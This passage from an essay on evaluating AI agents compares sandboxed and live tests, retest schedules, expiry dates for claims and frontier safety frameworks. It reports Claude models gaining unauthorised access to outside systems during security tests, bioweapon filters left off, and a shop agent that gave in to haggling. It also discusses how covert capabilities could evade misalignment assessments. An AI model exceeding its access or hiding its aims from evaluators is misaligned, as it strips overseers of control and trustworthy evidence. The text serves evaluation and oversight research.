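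Human help makes the result harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues allow it because they want to find the most an agent can do, which gives institutions early warning of abilities that may soon be common. A company that plans to leave its agent unattended needs a different measure, because without help the work would have stopped at each of the five points where people intervened in the App Store run.

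### The case for matched conditions

Zhu, Sun and colleagues defend sandboxes by first considering which claim a test has to support. Live services are a poor setting for comparing models because the comparison needs matched conditions. If an agent with live web search gives a wrong answer, the score alone can't show whether the model reasoned badly or the search engine returned poor pages. BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, has this weakness. BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection of verified documents, so a difference between two models is much easier to attribute to the models.

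Zhu and colleagues also answer the objection that sandboxes are unrealistic. Evaluators can match conditions without freezing the world or making every run identical. They can use a simulator that reproduces the same random events for each agent, or run agents on live services in repeated pairs. The booking company could toss a coin each morning to decide which of two agents handles that day's live bookings. Over several months, both agents would face a similar mix of outside changes. But if one agent's cancellations led restaurants to demand deposits, the other would face those deposits too.

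Zhu and colleagues accept live conditions for testing claims about finished products, as long as all the agents face the same mix of tasks, access rules, scoring and budget. They draw a comparison with motor racing, where a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better. Similarly, the shop did better in the second phase of Project Vend, but that phase didn't establish how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

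This is a convincing defence of sandboxes for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the result holds in a changed environment. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of test conditions can establish robustness to every deployment setting. Even a fair ranking can reverse when the site changes, as it did for the two booking agents with different sensitivities.

Live records can make a sandbox more realistic. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 vending machines using six months of sales records from 99 real ones. They checked the simulated demand against eight weeks of later sales at 67 machines. Total simulated sales were within 0.7% of the real total, but the errors for each machine and week added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that used the previous four weeks' average.

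Shi and colleagues set the customers' response to prices themselves, without checking how real customers respond. Since the agents choose the prices, the effects of the agents' own decisions are the least certain part of the simulation. The simulated customers also can't haggle.

### A live test is also a snapshot

A live test runs in the real environment, so it avoids the risk that a sandboxed copy is out of date before the test begins. Later changes to the environment still make its result less valid, just as they do for a sandboxed test. The result of the App Store run applies to Apple's review process in early 2026. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the run four weeks before publication, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. If Apple tightens its checks in response, the test will have helped change the review process that later agents face.

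A single live run doesn't show how long its result will stay valid, because evaluators can't rearrange Apple's forms to see how much the result changes. One app also won't provoke the reaction that thousands would.

Longer live tests capture more of these reactions. Over many months, Anthropic's staff discovered the shop, exploited it, tried new tricks and grew bored. A two-week trial would have captured only the beginning. But Anthropic kept changing the agent, so the long record mixes results from different versions of it.

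### Which claims suit which test

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One model is better than another under stated conditions | Sandbox with the same harness and budget for both |
| One finished agent serves customers better than another this month | Live trial that assigns days or customers at random |
| An agent is able to do a whole job | Open-world evaluation, even with one run |
| An agent fails in fewer than 5% of today's bookings | Hundreds of runs, either live or in a sandbox that matches live results |
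| An agent can cope with a redesigned page | Sandbox with altered copies of the page |
| Customers can exploit an agent in ways its developer has not imagined | Live test with people who have a reason to try |
| A known trick works on one attempt in ten | Sandbox that repeats the trick many times |

Evaluators can discover a failure in a live test and then use a sandbox to measure how often it happens. Anthropic's staff showed that Claudius gave discounts to people who pressed for them. Evaluators could simulate a hundred haggling customers and measure how often each new version gives them a discount. They would still need to test with real customers from time to time, because the staff who stopped asking for discounts moved on to other tricks.

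## How long should a result be relied on before a new test?

Sandboxed and live tests both go out of date, so anyone who relies on one has to decide when to repeat it. They can do so at fixed intervals, after a triggering event, or when the result reaches an expiry date based on its safety margin and the drift rate.

### The cost of a fixed interval

If a harmful change occurs at a random time between two tests, it lasts half the interval on average before the next test finds it. As an invented example, suppose a test of the booking agent costs $10,000, harmful changes occur about twice a year, and each one costs the company $12,000 for every month it goes unnoticed.

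| Interval | Testing, per month | Unnoticed changes, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 3 months | $3,333 | $3,000 | $6,333 |
| 6 months | $1,667 | $6,000 | $7,667 |
| 12 months | $833 | $12,000 | $12,833 |

The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2 × cost of a test ÷ (harmful changes per month × monthly cost of each))

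In this example, the interval is 3.2 months. Because the rule uses a square root, a company that overestimates the rate of harmful changes by a factor of four tests only twice as often as it should.

### What a trigger can miss

A new tool, a new group of users, wider access, an incident or a drift alarm might trigger a new test. Testing in response to such events uses few resources when none occur, and a test can start within days of one, but only if somebody notices it.

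Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. A rule requiring a new test after any incident would have led to one about seven months late in that case.

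Retesting only when something changes also can't reveal an assumption that was false from the start. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A routine check that the filters were running could have found the gap in the first month.

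Triggers work better when combined with regular tests at a fixed interval, because the changes that triggers miss could otherwise last indefinitely. If triggers catch 70% of the booking agent's harmful changes almost immediately, the regular tests only need to catch the other 30%, and the best interval between them rises from 3.2 months to 5.8.

### Expiry dates

Claims based on the same test can expire at different times. If the agent's failure rate rises by up to one percentage point a month after the earlier test of 1,000 tasks, the claim that it fails in under 5% of bookings can be relied on for 2.1 months, and the claim that it fails in under 10% can be relied on for 7.1 months.

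*The AI Evaluability Gap* likewise recommends scheduling a new test according to how fast the evidence decays, not by a fixed calendar schedule. As an illustration, it multiplies the initial confidence in a decision by e^(−λt) after t months, where λ is the monthly decay rate. If confidence starts at 95% and the decision requires 80%, the evidence lasts 3.4 months when λ is 0.05 and 26 days when λ is 0.2. The paper warns that real decay often happens in jumps.

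Confidence in a result can also rise with time. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how people used the model, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Months of use are a kind of test for a model that doesn't change, but they reveal only failures that somebody would notice.

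An expiry date based on the fastest plausible drift will often arrive while the result is still valid. The company can avoid some unnecessary tests by retesting after a set amount of change instead. If the failure rate rises by half a point for each 1% of interfaces changed, a margin of 2.1 points allows 4.2% of them to change. The company would retest at that limit or on a fallback date, whichever came first.

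### What current rules respond to

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) combines all three approaches. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society, signatories must explain why the risks are acceptable and what safety margins they have allowed. They must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification, and update their report if one occurs.

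Some of the Code's other triggers concern the model, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. Others concern the environment, such as changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. The last of these is close to a legal version of the fixed-environment assumption.

The Code also requires an update every six months for a developer's most capable models, but the developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. The regular update is therefore mainly a check on the model. If only the environment has changed, somebody has to notice the change before the other triggers apply.

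Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calls for a risk report every three to six months. These regular reports can reflect changes in either the models or their environment. The October 2024 version tied reassessment more closely to changes in the model. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

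In a June progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. One advantage of periodic assessments is that they cover models that staff use but the public never receives. METR's pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered agents inside four companies, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March.

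The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties new tests to specific events. These include new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights. All of these follow from OpenAI's own decisions. The framework responds to one outside change by letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. That adjustment could relax the standard, and it doesn't require a new test of OpenAI's model.

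Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it defines as dangerous. The thresholds are meant to give warning if a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This safety margin allows for progress in the model. The framework also provides for reviews of safeguards after release, based partly on information from the model's use, which can reveal changes in the environment.

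The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach with its predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could update a hospital's sepsis model using data from newer patients. This makes it easier to repair a device after its environment changes, but the hospital or manufacturer still needs monitoring to detect changes in the patients, because the authorisation only covers changes to the device.

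The rules can also change between tests. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold changes the safety margin even if the model and its environment stay the same, so evaluators need to state which version of the rules they used for each result.

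### What would end a claim about July 2026?

Anthropic published that risk report on 14 August, but it describes the company's models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The rating in February was very low, according to The Next Web, and in the spring Anthropic assessed the risk as very low but higher than before.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight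 and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

How long the claim lasts depends partly on why METR agreed with it. If METR had agreed because of good alignment training, some of the benefit might have carried over to the next model. But METR agreed because the models' capabilities were limited, which gives no such support for a stronger model. Even the July models could do more with a better harness, although their weights stay the same.

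| Event | Effect on the July claim | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using a stronger model | The claim doesn't cover that model | Trigger for new models |
| A July model gets better tools or more computing time | It may exceed the capabilities that METR relied on | Trigger for harness changes |
| A July model gets access to more systems | The same misbehaviour can do more harm | Trigger for wider access |
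| Staff gradually check less of its work | Safeguards weaken without any single event | Regular test |
| Better tests reveal hidden abilities | The claim was wrong from the start | Better tests, whatever the schedule |

The case in the last row is a serious possibility. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that much of Anthropic's argument depends on models lacking strong covert capabilities, which are abilities to pursue a hidden aim without revealing it in their written reasoning or actions. The evidence that models lack them is that they do badly in tests of such abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities.

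Setting an expiry date also requires knowing the margin, which is how much further a model's capabilities could rise before the risk stopped being low. In a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded from all the evidence that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement is useful, but it doesn't show how large the margin is.

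If the claim covered each new model that a company adopted, how long it lasted would depend on its margin. Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a margin of a factor k lasts 3.6 × log₂ k months, so a factor of 2 lasts 3.6 months and a factor of 10 lasts about 12. METR's review appeared 97 days after 15 July, when a claim with a margin of 2 would have had less than two weeks left.

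This calculation is only a rough guide, because misalignment risk depends on more than skill at software tasks. Even measures of general progress can disagree. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on one capability index, or about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

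A trigger can also be hard to apply when it depends on a disputed measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A claim can instead state which models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope. A minor update then needs no new test, provided evaluators can tell that it is still within scope.

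### Frequent tests or narrower claims?

Frequent testing is expensive and can make the test less informative. Suppose developers try twelve versions of the booking agent, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and test each on 500 tasks. If the sampling errors are independent, the lowest measured failure rate will average about 3.4%. A company that releases that version because of its score will wrongly believe it has a margin of 1.6 percentage points.

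This error comes from choosing between versions. If the company tests one unchanged agent every month and reports every result, repetition doesn't make the agent look better. The company can therefore test often if it keeps a separate set of tasks for release decisions and doesn't let developers tune the agent to them. Some incentive remains because, as Mowshowitz points out, a company is likely to manage what it knows it will measure.

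A company can retest less often if it makes a narrower claim. In an earlier example, a 3-point margin lasted only about six weeks, mainly because of changes to login and payment steps. If the company limits its claim to bookings whose login and payment pages match the tested copy, only layout changes can use up the margin, and the claim lasts fifteen months.

The drawback is that the claim covers fewer bookings over time. If each booking uses one of those pages and 1% of them change every month, about 14% of bookings fall outside the claim by the end. The company also has to check each page before relying on the result. This approach still suits a booking agent, because a program can easily compare pages. It is less useful to a company that uses the newest AI models, because a lasting claim about July's models doesn't help it decide what to do with October's.

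### A schedule for the booking agent

The booking company can use the narrower claim as a fallback while it renews the general one. Its schedule has four rules:

1. The claim that the agent fails in under 5% of bookings expires 64 days (2.1 months) after the evaluators copy the site.
2. If 3% of bookings reach a payment form, the company reduces the agent's access that day and orders a new test.
3. If the company wants to change the model, harness or permissions, it tests the new version first and keeps the old one in use.
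4. With reduced access, the agent completes only bookings that need no payment and use pages matching the tested copy. For the rest, it fills in the details and the customer takes over. The same limit applies if the claim expires before a new test is finished.

Suppose a test takes two weeks and always gives the same margin.

| Date | Event | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Evaluators copy the site and begin the test | None |
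| 15 March | The agent passes, and the claim expires on 4 May | Full |
| 2 April | Payment forms reach 3% of bookings, and a new test begins | Reduced |
| 16 April | The agent passes with deposits included, and the new expiry date is 5 June | Full |
| 1 May | The company wants to add stored payment cards and begins a test | Full, without stored cards |
| 15 May | The new version passes, and its expiry date is 4 July | Full, with stored cards |
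| 20 June | Evaluators copy the site for the next scheduled test | Full |

In April, the company reduced the agent's access instead of keeping full access and asking customers to approve each booking. Taking actions away from an agent is more dependable than adding an approval step. Testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment missed most dangerous commands when they approved each one by hand. If the company handles 10,000 bookings a month and 15% fall outside the reduced access level, customers have to finish about 700 bookings themselves during the two weeks.

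Even without triggers, the company must start a new test every 50 days to have the result before the old claim expires. That is about seven tests a year, or $73,000 at the earlier price. The company would test nearly twice as often as under the cheapest fixed interval, because the expiry date is based on the fastest drift the company allows for, while the fixed interval minimises average cost. If each test took six weeks, the company would need about 17 a year, so it may save more by speeding up its tests than by making each one cheaper.

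Testing on this schedule could miss harm to diners if the agent's own cancellations are causing restaurants to require deposits. Each new copy of the site includes the latest deposits, and a new version of the agent may learn to handle them. The agent could then pass every test while restaurants keep tightening their terms and diners end up worse off than before the agent was released. To detect this, the company would need to compare cities with and without the agent.
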